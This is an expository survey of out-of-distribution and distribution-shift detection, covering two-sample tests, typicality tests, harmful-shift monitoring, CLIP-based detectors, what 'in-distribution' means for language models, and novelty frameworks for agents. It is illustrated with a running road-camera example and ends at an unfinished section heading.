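The count can work even if some labels are wrong. If the software recognizes 90% of bicycles and mistakes 5% of other road users for bicycles, the share labelled "bicycle" rises from 13.5% to 39% when bicycles go from 10% to 40% of road users. But if it gave that label to 30% of bicycles and 30% of everything else, the share would stay at 30% and the count would not reveal the change. Black box shift detection, which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018, formalizes the difference by requiring that the true class shares can be calculated from the predicted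 shares and the classifier's known error rates. If they can, and only the class shares have changed, a test on the predictions is enough to detect the change.

### Which combination of methods works best

Rabanser and colleagues tested how well such methods detect a wider range of shifts in MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They added noise to images, altered them to fool the classifier, and rotated, moved or enlarged them. They also removed some or all of the images of one class, and combined some of these changes. Most changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

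They reduced each image to fewer numbers, for example with an autoencoder or the outputs of an ordinary classifier, and then applied a two-sample test at the 5% level. The table shows how often some combinations of reduction method and test detected a shift, averaged over all simulated shifts.

| Numbers tested | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
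| Class probabilities | Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder | Maximum mean discrepancy | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Predicted labels | Chi-squared test on the counts | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | Accuracy against guessing | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best overall combination was separate tests on the class probabilities, which any classifier already produces. These probabilities are an unreliable sign of where a single input came from, but a two-sample test only needs their distribution to change, whether unfamiliar pictures make the classifier more confident or less.

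Detection depended heavily on the type of change. When the new data contained only zeros, some of them rotated, moved or enlarged, the winning combination detected the shift every time with 20 images. When images of one class were missing, it detected the shift only 7% of the time with 200 images and 40% with 1,000. The mildest version removed a tenth of one class, which lowers its share only from about 10% to 9%, a far subtler change than the one on the cycle path.

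Shifts that affected only some of the images were also harder to detect. With 100 images, the detection rate was 64% when the shift affected all of them and 25% when it affected a tenth of them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may be better suited to shifts that affect only a small share of the images.

### Single inputs and windows in one framework

Most detectors can be used to judge either a single input or a whole dataset. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) presents single-input detection and window detection as two hypothesis tests on the same scores, where a window is a fixed number of consecutive or grouped inputs. The paper combines 14 detectors using methods from meta-analysis, the statistical practice of pooling the results of several studies.

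They first convert each detector's score into a p-value, the share of reference images that look at least as strange. They then combine k p-values with Fisher's method:

−2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k).

If two detectors give a picture p-values of 8% and 6%, neither rejects it at the 5% level. Fisher's formula combines these p-values into a score of 10.7, which two independent tests on an ordinary picture would reach only 3% of the time, so together the detectors reject it. Detectors that score the same picture tend to agree, so Dadalto and colleagues also correct for correlation. To judge a window of images, they use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare its combined scores with those of 1,000 reference images.

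With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the combined score detected single images of new classes from OpenImage-O with an AUROC of 93.0%, and windows of three such images with 95.7%. The same change raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 84.1% to 89.0%. With windows of eight, the combined score perfectly separated ordinary windows from those containing only new classes, although mixed windows were harder. Combining detectors also protected against choosing a bad one. On windows of three artistic renditions of known classes, GradNorm reached only 49.7%, no better than chance, while the combined score reached 94.3%.

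They also moved a window of 64 images along a stream in which corruptions such as noise gradually became more severe. The average combined score had a mean correlation of 0.96 with the classifier's hidden accuracy over 19 kinds of corruption, and the maximum softmax probability did equally well. Accuracy fell as the corruption grew in these streams, so the result is weaker evidence about how the scores behave under shifts that change the images without causing mistakes.

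However, waiting for a window to fill takes time. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared ready-made tools for monitoring aerial photographs. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% on its original source of photographs to 84% on another source with matching classes. Six single-image detectors separated the two sources with AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. The Cramér–von Mises test, which resembles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, consistently detected the shift with windows of just 16 images, while some other tests needed more. The reported detection rate covers only shifted windows, so it doesn't measure the tests' false alarm rate.

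The single-image detectors took between about 0.1 and 4 milliseconds per image. For the window tests, Almansour and Tonguz measured only the computing time, not the time needed to collect the images, which varies by application. A drone that takes a picture every two seconds needs 32 seconds to fill a window of 16. That delay may be acceptable for noticing a change of season but not for avoiding an obstacle.

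### Group anomalies

Sometimes the data consist of many batches, and the task is to find the anomalous ones. *Isolation Distributional Kernel* (2020) formally defines a group anomaly as a set of points from a distribution unlike those that generate the normal groups, and requires that such sets be rare. This is outlier detection applied to groups instead of single inputs.

The members of an anomalous group may each look normal, like the jammed scanner's identical zeros. A detector that first finds strange points and then checks whether they belong together would miss such a group. *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection* (2014) instead treats each group as a sample from a distribution and looks for unusual distributions. One application is particle physics, where a set of collisions can be anomalous even if no single collision is.

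*GLAD* (2014), a method for social media, detects something close to label shift within a group. It assumes that all groups contain the same roles, such as job titles or article topics, and treats a group as anomalous if it mixes them in unusual proportions. It scores a group by how likely its members would be under the normal proportions. For the road camera, each hour could be a group, and an hour with a bicycle race would be anomalous even if every bicycle looked ordinary.

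*Group Anomaly Detection using Deep Generative Models* (2018) separates these distribution-based anomalies from point-based ones, such as a suspicious region in a mammogram. It assumes the groups are already defined. How they are defined affects which anomalies can be detected, because a twenty-minute bicycle race might dominate the data for its hour but barely change the day's proportions.

### Typicality tests

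A typicality test checks whether a batch is about as probable as ordinary batches under a generative model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, developed one because such models sometimes give outliers a higher density than the training data. For a batch of M inputs, their statistic is

| (1/M) Σ (−ln p(x_m)) − H |,

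where H is the average of −ln p(x) over the training data. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, an unusually probable batch is as suspicious as an unusually improbable one. If H is 10, a batch that averages 8 departs from it as much as one that averages 12. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of size M from held-out ordinary data and find the difference that 99% of them stay below.

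Larger batches helped a great deal. Using Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. But more data can't help this test if the model gives both distributions the same average probability. PixelCNN, another generative model, gave pictures of letters almost the same range of probabilities as the clothing it had trained on, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters. A test based on the maximum mean discrepancy, which used more information from the model and the images, flagged every batch of ten.

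The test also detected only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images when the model had trained on CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have different classes. Their images look so similar, though, that heavily overlapping probabilities are unsurprising.

These failures show the same limit as the red and blue cars with equal scores, and no batch is large enough to overcome it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their reduced representations, but think such undetected shifts are unlikely unless someone creates them deliberately.

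### Significant shifts that do no harm

A large enough sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. If every score rises by 0.02 instead of 0.2, the share of flagged pictures rises only from 5% to 5.2%, but a test on the average of 50,000 scores will still detect the shift 99.8% of the time. A small p-value is strong evidence that a difference exists, but it doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

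Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between MNIST's training and test images, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. The difference was most visible in the digit 6, which leans slightly to the right in the training images. One p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the shift did not harm the classifier. They found another harmless shift in COIL-100, a collection of objects photographed from all sides. The tests easily told apart views from the two halves of the circle, but the classifier remained accurate. Mougan and colleagues describe a simpler case, where a feature changes but the model doesn't use it.

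To judge whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues used the domain classifier to pick the images that looked most typical of the new data, then compared the original classifier's predictions for those images with the true labels. Low accuracy suggests a harmful shift. The check required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images, but because these are the most unusual ones, it may exaggerate the harm to a batch in which most images are ordinary.

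Label shift can raise or lower the error rate. Suppose the road camera's software mislabels 30% of bicycles and 5% of everything else. If the share of bicycles rises from 10% to 40%, the error rate doubles from 7.5% to 15%. If the share falls to 2% instead, the error rate drops to 5.5%. A test for label shift could raise an alarm in both cases. But relabelling the scooters changed the error rate without changing the pictures, so a test on the pictures would raise no alarm.

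### Monitoring a stream for harm

An operator will want to check a camera's stream of pictures repeatedly. If the tests are daily and independent, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The operator could divide the 5% among all the tests, but each test would then be stricter, and real changes would take longer to detect.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, address both problems with a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, and make it respond only to harm. They argue that the distinction between harmful and benign shifts matters more for an alarm than the one between covariate and label shift. Their null hypothesis is

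H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε,

where R_S is the model's error rate on data like its training data, R_T is its error rate in use, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. The test has three steps:

1. Use labelled examples from before deployment to compute an upper bound on R_S.
2. As true labels arrive during use, keep updating a lower bound on R_T that is valid at all times simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound on R_T exceeds the upper bound on R_S by more than ε.

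In one of their simulations, 1,000 labelled examples put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm threshold would be 17.5%. An observed error rate of 18% might not trigger the alarm, because the lower bound on the new error rate must exceed the threshold. In return, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit, however long monitoring continues.

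They tested a network trained on clean digits with a tolerance of 10 points. Of three corruptions, only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. A test for any distribution shift could also have raised an alarm for the other two.

Vovk and colleagues propose an alternative, the conformal test martingale, which tracks the winnings from a series of bets against the hypothesis that the data are independent draws from one distribution. It raises an alarm when the winnings become large enough. But Podkopaev and Ramdas show that it misses a harmful shift that is already present when monitoring starts, because all the new inputs then resemble one another. The winnings can also shrink over time as the changed data become the norm.

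Their own test has a different weakness when the distribution changes over time, because it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 100 days and then jumps to 30%. With the same number of pictures each day and a tolerance of 5 points, the average doesn't exceed 15% until the 34th bad day, even if the operator knows every error rate exactly. One remedy is to start a new test at each time step and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does, but this weakens the guarantee. With a limit of 5% for each test, false alarms are guaranteed only to be at least 20 steps apart on average.

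The delay also depends on how harmful the shift is. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a method whose expected delay is shorter when the model's error increases more.

A shortage of true labels often limits monitoring. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) supplement a few true labels with labels from a second model. Suppose the second model's labels give the deployed model an error rate of 12% on 1,000 unlabelled pictures. On 50 other pictures that have true labels, the second model's labels give an error rate of 10%, but the actual rate is 14%. In its simplest form, the method adds this 4-point difference to the 12% and estimates an error rate of 16%. The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, but better labels from that model make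 it more precise and can trigger the alarm earlier. Methods that use no true labels have to assume that the deployed model's confidence is well calibrated, which is difficult to check after a shift.

### Using a batch to judge its members

An alarm about a batch can also be hard to interpret if only some of its inputs have changed. If a tenth of 500 pictures each score 2 higher than usual, the average rises by 0.2, as it did when snow raised every score by 0.2. The test on the average detects both changes more than 99% of the time but can't tell them apart. A single-input threshold helps because it flags about 64% of the changed pictures when only a tenth have changed.

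Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, use the rest of a batch to judge each picture in it. Their method, DART, is for streams where the same conditions affect known and new classes, as when snow covers both cars and horses. Compared with sunny training pictures, all of these may look strange. Compared with each other, the cars and horses may still form two groups. DART tries to find and follow those groups:

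1. In the first batch, it uses the maximum softmax probability to divide the pictures into provisional known and unknown groups.
2. It averages the network's features within each group to produce two prototypes.
3. In the next batch, it scores each picture by its distances from the two prototypes and divides the pictures again.
4. It leaves out pictures far from their assigned prototype, recomputes the averages and blends them with the old prototypes.

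If d_K is the distance to the known prototype and d_U the distance to the unknown one, the score is 1 − d_K / (d_K + d_U). A picture at distance 2 from the known prototype and 6 from the unknown one scores 0.75, so it is closer to the known group. DART averages this score over several layers of the network, because blur mainly affects the early layers and some other corruptions mainly affect the later ones. It also checks periodically whether the two prototypes have swapped places.

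On ImageNet, DART's AUROC was higher than that of earlier methods by at least 9 points on images with 15 types of corruption and by about 5 points on clean images. But the main tests used batches with equal numbers of known and unknown images, whereas on a road only one picture in a thousand might show a horse. DART's rule for dividing a batch looks for the best split even when there aren't two groups, so it might divide a batch containing only cars into ordinary and unusual cars. A picture's score can also depend on which pictures came before it, and DART needs an initial batch to form its prototypes before it can judge a picture on its own.

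## Do the categories hold for models pretrained on web-scale data?

The road camera's engineers knew that their training pictures contained no horses or snow. An engineer building such a system today might start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, which almost certainly include both. A horse on the road would then resemble some of the training data, but the operator still doesn't want the software to count it as a pedestrian.

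Changes in conditions raise the same difficulty. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C, a standard set of blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs, is no longer OOD for models trained on web images, because those faults are common on the web. They designed six stranger distortions, one of which rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures. Models did worse on these than on ImageNet-C, but that is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because the team had tuned the most severe level until either people or a standard model could only guess. A more direct comparison measured each set's distance from a large collection of web images, which was about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

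### How CLIP scores an image against a list of names

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which gives a picture and a fitting caption similar features. Its image and text networks learned to do this from 400 million captioned images. The paper turns CLIP into a classifier by using class names as candidate captions and choosing the best match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies only the class names.

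Such a classifier still has to choose one of the names, even for a horse. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, added a way to reject an image, called maximum concept matching:

1. The user lists the class names, and a template turns each into a caption such as "this is a photo of a car".
2. CLIP computes features for the captions and the picture.
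3. For each class i, the detector computes the cosine similarity s_i between the picture's features and the caption's. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. The detection score is the largest softmax value, max_i exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ), where τ is a constant, usually 1.
5. The detector rejects the picture if the score is below a threshold that, for example, 95% of pictures of the listed classes reach.

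Suppose a picture of a snow-covered car has a similarity of 0.23 to "car" and 0.15 to both "bicycle" and "pedestrian", while a picture of a horse has 0.23 to "pedestrian", 0.21 to "bicycle" and 0.20 to "car". The highest similarity is 0.23 for both pictures, so it can't separate them. After a softmax, the highest probability is 35.1% for the car and 33.9% for the horse, and the lowest it could be with three names is 33.3%. The difference is small, but a threshold between the two values is enough to separate the pictures. Ming and colleagues explain that an object missing from the list of names tends to match all of them about equally well.

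If the operator adds "horse" to the list, the same picture becomes in-distribution without retraining. Ming and colleagues accept this consequence and define OOD relative to the classes in the user's task, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining.

Other methods also give CLIP names to reject. NegLabel selects words far in meaning from the user's classes, and EOE uses a language model to name things that look like those classes. CLIPN trains a second text network to represent "no". These are roughly textual versions of outlier exposure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* that the "unknown" classes in such work are often unknown only as images, because the method already has text for them.

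The table shows AUROCs in percent from a comparison by Miyai and colleagues. The first two tests use all of ImageNet as the known classes. The last splits related ImageNet classes into known and unknown halves.

| Method | Text for unknown classes | Distant new classes | Similar new classes | Related classes within ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum concept matching | None | 90.7 | 68.9 | 74.3 |
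| NegLabel | Words from a large vocabulary | 94.2 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| EOE | Names from a language model | 93.0 | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| CLIPN | Learned "no" captions | 94.1 | 80.9 | 77.1 |

Every method does much worse when the new classes resemble the known ones. In the last column, NegLabel even does worse than the plain score, perhaps because words chosen to be unlike the known classes help little in detecting new classes that are similar to them.

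### The revised map and its publication counts

Miyai and colleagues posted their revision of the five-task tree in July 2024 and updated it in June 2025. For models like CLIP, they define an input as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. They argue that the older definitions fail here because CLIP may easily recognize an image the user wants rejected. The new definition also settles the dispute over the snow-covered car, which the detector should accept because "car" is one of the named classes.

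In Miyai and colleagues' account, open-set recognition has merged into "hard OOD detection", where researchers take the known and unknown classes from a single dataset, as open-set researchers always did. One-class novelty detection has become inactive because performance on its common datasets is already around 99%. The multi-class version suits CLIP badly because it treats the known classes as one group, while CLIP is good at telling classes apart. Outlier detection has also become inactive. They attribute this to CLIP needing only a little task data, which leaves less to clean.

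Industrial anomaly detection is still an active field, and its definition hasn't changed, because a scratched nut is defective however many scratched nuts the model has seen. Engineers can also describe many defects in advance and write captions for them, an advantage that OOD detection lacks. OOD researchers consider it cheating to write captions for the unknown classes, since those classes could be anything. Captions don't cover every defect, though. For example, MVTec-AD includes a metal nut lying upside down as a fault, and a detector can identify it only by comparing it with a picture of a normal nut.

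Miyai and colleagues support this account by listing 50 papers that use vision-language models and were published in leading conferences and journals between 2021 and April 2025. The list has 26 papers on OOD detection, 21 on sensory anomaly detection, three on semantic anomaly or novelty detection, and one each on open-set recognition and outlier detection. These counts add up to 52 because two papers appear under both kinds of anomaly detection.

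These counts are good evidence of where researchers who use CLIP publish, but weaker evidence about the problems themselves. The single open-set paper reflects a change of name, since according to the survey the problem continues as hard OOD detection. Researchers who train their own classifiers still publish open-set methods, such as *SphOR* in 2025, but the counts exclude them. The counts also start with CLIP, so they include no earlier figures that could show a decline in any field.

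The 99% result is better evidence, but only about particular datasets. Miyai and colleagues concede that finer-grained datasets could revive one-class novelty detection. No method in the table reached 78% on related ImageNet classes, which suggests that the task is still difficult. Outlier detection is still needed to remove bad data from the collections used to train models like CLIP, even if that work appears under other names.

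### What a list of names leaves out

A user can list classes that the model can't tell apart. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than three million small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine, including grains from 12 types of wheat. If a user gives CLIP the names of those 12 types, all the wheat grains are in-distribution by definition, even if CLIP can't name any of them correctly. Guérin and colleagues' "model scope" concerns whether the model gets the answer right.

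In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) object that researchers have mostly tested CLIP-based detectors on ordinary photographs of objects, CLIP's "comfort zone", and often don't report whether CLIP classifies the known images correctly. CLIP is much less accurate on textures and satellite images. When the known classes were textures, CLIP was very poor at detecting similar new textures, and a small network trained on textures did much better. They therefore average the class probabilities of three classifiers: a network trained on the user's data, CLIP given the class names, and a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features. If these give "pedestrian" 94%, 40% and 50% for the horse, their disagreement lowers the average to 61%, which makes the horse easier to reject.

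*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared zero-shot CLIP models trained on data from the same source and found that those which classified the known images more accurately also tended to detect OOD images better. An engineer could use this result to choose between models, but it doesn't show whether the chosen model is right about a particular image.

Web-scale pretraining can also make novelty harder to test. A class missing from the user's list may have appeared thousands of times in pretraining, so a high AUROC may not show that a detector can handle something new. Krumpl and colleagues warn that this overlap can inflate results, for instance when the test images come from a collection that researchers also use for pretraining.

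Overlap can also lower results. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer to classify CIFAR-10. The unknown images showed 30 ImageNet classes, so the pretraining data had included those classes. With maximum softmax probability as the detection score, a network pretrained with labels detected the unknown images with an AUROC of 95.8%. One pretrained without labels, using MoCo v2, reached only 69.4%, although the two classified CIFAR-10 about equally well. The gap was only 1.3 to 3.5 points on three sets of low-resolution images that looked unlike ImageNet's.

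Their explanation is that pretraining with labels packs each class into a tight cluster. Without labels, the images of a class stay scattered, and some fall in a region that the new last layer assigns to a known class. They report that CLIP has the same weakness. To fix it, they ignore the last layer and measure how close an image's pretrained features are to those of known examples.

It is hard to tell how much overlap matters in general. *OpenPatch* (2023), which proposes a detector for 3D objects, repeated its pretraining without any classes related to the test. Performance fell slightly, and the paper attributes most of the drop to the smaller amount of pretraining data. Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a dataset's distance from a set of pretraining images and how well CLIP detected OOD images. *OODBench* (2026) tries to measure the overlap directly for multimodal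 models, which take in both images and text. It estimates with 95% confidence that for at least 90% of open models, no more than 5% of its OOD material overlaps with the training data. Outsiders can't run that check on closed models because they don't have the training data.

### What "in-distribution" means for a language model

A chatbot usually has no list of classes, so researchers have to choose something else to compare an input with. Suppose a council fine-tunes a large language model on past questions about parking permits, and forbids it to discuss anything else or to reveal personal data. The possible reference points disagree about quite ordinary messages:

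| Message | Common in the pretraining data? | Like the fine-tuning data? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I renew my permit?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A request for a soup recipe | Yes | No | No |
| A permit question in a language rare on the web | No | Only in topic | Yes |
| A polite request for the address on a neighbour's permit | Yes | Largely | No |

Comparison with the pretraining data is closest to the original meaning. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* makes this comparison when it describes shifts of language, subject area or task relative to the training corpus. But hardly anyone knows what the corpus lacks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. Adding one typo to each of a chosen share of the words then produces text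 that is new to the model, in an amount the experimenters control. Nobody can do the same for a model trained on the web.

Other researchers use the fine-tuning data as the reference. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a detector that compares a text's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original one. If fine-tuning makes a permit question 100 times as probable and a soup recipe a tenth as probable, the ratio separates them however common soup recipes are on the web. The original model roughly estimates how likely the text is when it comes from elsewhere, the quantity that Li, Lu and colleagues said a density model lacks.

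*Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026), a paper on choosing training examples, counts text as in-distribution if it resembles what the model would write. It found that a few words, such as conjunctions and transitions, account for most of the difference between a model's answers and answers written by people. By this standard, a correct and ordinary answer can be OOD because of its style.

The last column of the table, what the operator allows, is the furthest from a statistical definition. *At the Edge of Understanding* also treats jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safety rules, as OOD input. Some jailbreaks look bizarre, but the request for the neighbour's address is fluent and close to the fine-tuning questions, so a detector of unfamiliar text would probably not flag it.

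*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the user's goals, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule, as well as the inputs, as part of a language model's distribution. If the council starts grading the chatbot on brevity, the distribution shifts even if residents keep sending the same messages. As with the relabelled scooters, a detector that uses only the inputs could not detect this shift.

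Miyai and colleagues see OOD detection for multimodal chat models turning into "unsolvable problem detection", where the model should decline a question that has no good answer. The correct option may be missing, all the options may be irrelevant, or the question may not fit the picture. One example is a photograph of a horse with the options "car", "bicycle" and "bus". The picture itself can be completely familiar, because the task depends on whether the question has an answer. A model succeeds on the main measure only if it answers the ordinary version of a question correctly and also declines the unsolvable version. A model that gets 80 of 100 ordinary questions right and declines 50 of their unsolvable partners therefore scores between 30% and 50%. In the survey's results, LLaVA-1.5 failed completely to withhold answers and GPT-4V did better, but both models date from 2023.

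### An experiment on what each model recognizes

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) return to defining OOD by what a model can recognize. They call a concept OOD for a model if the model fails to match a picture of it with its name, so the same picture can be OOD for one model and not for another. They tested 37 models that match images with text, including versions of CLIP and its successors.

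They began with 560 phrases in seven categories, among them fictional things, concepts affected by the passage of time, and pictures containing words that contradict what they show. They collected images by web search and image generation, then removed those close to common or known rare categories, which left 30,752. From these they selected a harder set of 14,285 images that an early version of CLIP matched poorly with their phrases.

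Similarity values aren't comparable between models, so each model needed its own threshold:

1. They took 2,000 background images from four standard datasets, including handwritten digits and pets.
2. For each background image, they recorded its highest similarity to any of the 553 phrases that still had pictures.
3. They sorted these values and used the 1,901st as the threshold, so that about 5% of background images would exceed it.
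4. They counted a test image as recognized if its similarity to its own phrase was above the threshold.

Recognition rates ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set and from 0.5% to 59.6% on the harder one. Newer models were not reliably better. On the harder set, the average rose from 22.8% for models released in 2021 to 48.4% for those released in 2022, fell to 41.1% for 2023, and reached 52.4% for 2025. Between 2024 and 2025 that average rose by one percentage point, but results got worse in five of the seven categories on both sets.

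A model can rank the right phrase first and still fail this test, so the low rates don't show that the models would choose the wrong name. This happens if, for example, the threshold is 0.30 and a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to its own phrase and less to every other. The harder set may also contain more mislabelled pictures. Luo and colleagues initially kept wrong results from the web searches and relied on their filters to deal with them. But they chose the harder set by selecting pictures that matched their phrases poorly, and a picture that doesn't show its supposed concept would tend to do that. Web images make up 48% of the full set and 62% of the harder one, which is consistent with more mislabelling, although real photographs may simply be harder than generated ones.

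Comparisons between models are safer because all the models were tested on the same images. On the harder set, versions of OpenAI's CLIP differed by 23 points, so "outside what CLIP recognizes" has no fixed meaning unless the version is specified.

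## How do the categories apply to an agent that acts?

So far the road camera's software has only labelled what passed. Suppose it now uses the camera to steer a car. A wrong label affected only one picture, but a wrong turn changes the next picture, which the software must also act on. A system that works in such a loop is called an agent. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains agents by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the rule an agent learns for choosing actions is its policy.

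### What the loop changes

An agent's errors can accumulate and lead it to unfamiliar inputs even when its environment has not changed. Suppose driving software learned from a human who always kept to the middle of the lane. If the car drifts two centimetres to the left, the camera image differs slightly from those in training, so the next steering command is slightly worse. If each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1, the car is about 35 centimetres off after 30 steps. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) describes how such compounding errors drive a robot into OOD states that are hard to recover from.

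An agent can also avoid some shifts. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the hypothetical example of a delivery drone in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, a conceptual paper without experiments. The drone's engineers collect data on nearby traffic while it flies slowly and cautiously. If it later flies aggressively, its predictions about that traffic become dangerously inaccurate. The drone could keep its inputs familiar by continuing to fly cautiously, whereas a classifier can't control its inputs.

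An agent's inputs also depend on one another over time. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers train a vision system on shuffled pictures from many trips, while a single trip usually has one kind of weather. If a fifth of the training pictures show rain, a test that compares a whole trip with the training data could raise an alarm on any rainy trip.

The rules of the environment can change while every observation looks normal. For example, ice on a road can look like water, so the image and the steering command are both familiar, but the car slides. In reinforcement learning, these rules are called the dynamics. The transition function P(s′|s,a) describes them by giving the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s.

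### Novelty in the world, the observation and the agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define novelty separately for the world, for what an agent observes and for the agent's internal state. For the car, the framework works like this:

1. The world is in some state w, which includes the traffic, the weather and the grip of the road.
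2. A perceptual operator, here the camera, turns w into an observation x. The grip of the road doesn't appear in it.
3. The agent combines x with its internal state, enters a new internal state and chooses an action. Some internal states mean "this is novel".
4. The action helps to determine the next state of the world.
5. A record E contains every world state the agent has met, including those it has forgotten.
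6. A dissimilarity function D measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and a threshold δ sets how much difference to tolerate.
7. A regret function measures how much worse the agent's action was than the best one.

A new world state w′ is a world novelty if even the most similar state in the record is too different from it:

min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all w in E.

Suppose the car has driven on roads with a grip between 0.5 (wet) and 0.9 (dry), and the dissimilarity function D is the difference in grip. Ice with a grip of 0.1 differs from the nearest experience by 0.4, which is above a threshold of 0.2, so it is a world novelty. Observation novelty has the same form, but its dissimilarity function compares only what the agent can observe. Agent novelty occurs when the agent enters one of the internal states that mean "novel".

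Regret also has a version for each level. World regret compares the agent's action with the best action given the full state of the world, while observation regret compares it with the best action given only the agent's observations. At its own level, the agent can only estimate its regret. Suppose the car has a 30% chance of leaving its lane on the ice if it keeps its speed and a 2% chance if it slows down. If it keeps its speed, its world regret is 0.28, but its observation regret is zero if the best driver with only the camera would also have kept the same speed.

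Combining these levels gives several kinds of novelty, some of which overlap:

| Kind | Definition | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Novel in the world, in the observation and to the agent | A horse that the software flags |
| Ignored | Novel in the world or the observation, but not to the agent | A horse that the software takes for a pedestrian |
| Imperceptible | Novel in the world, but not in the observation | A crack in a bridge under the road |
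| Faux | Not novel in the world, but novel in the observation or to the agent | A transmission fault that scrambles the picture |
| Managed | Novel in the world, but with minimal regret | Snow-covered cars that the software avoids as well as clean ones |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret clearly disagree | The ice that looks like water |

The ice is also imperceptible if the dissimilarity function compares single pictures. If the function compares what happens next, the ice becomes an observation novelty once the car brakes.

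Boult and colleagues compare two worlds in CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed, but not gravity or the forces at work. The researchers start both worlds from the same observed state, apply the same action and measure how far apart the next states are.

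The next experiment used an agent that simulates each push before choosing one and never updates its model of the world. Reasonable changes to gravity or to the strength of its pushes didn't hurt its performance, even though they made its simulations wrong. A sideways force on the cart did hurt it, because that force changes which push is right. A perfect detector of changed dynamics would flag all of these changes, but the agent needs to respond only to the sideways force.

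The framework's users choose the dissimilarity and regret functions, so the quality of its answers depends on those choices. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) applies the framework to a world of handwritten pages, with a camera as the perceptual operator. An agent may have to transcribe the text, identify the writer or recognize the overall look of the page. An unknown writer is therefore a novelty for writer identification but not necessarily for transcription. For transcription, regret can be the share of characters the agent gets wrong.

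Their examples cover most of the kinds of novelty. A change in the paper's microscopic composition is imperceptible to a camera, and noise in the image can produce a faux novelty. A new language written in familiar characters is a managed novelty, since it hardly affects transcription. A stain that the agent keeps mistaking for a character is a nuisance novelty. But they treat the agent's predicted label as its internal state. This makes agent novelty the same as observation novelty and leaves only two of the three levels.

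A page also doesn't change in response to its reader. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) replaces the three spaces with one general kind of space, which users can combine as they like and link with functions. This can describe an agent's effect on the world, but the paper concentrates on predictors whose outputs don't affect what they observe.

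### What corresponds to semantic and covariate shift

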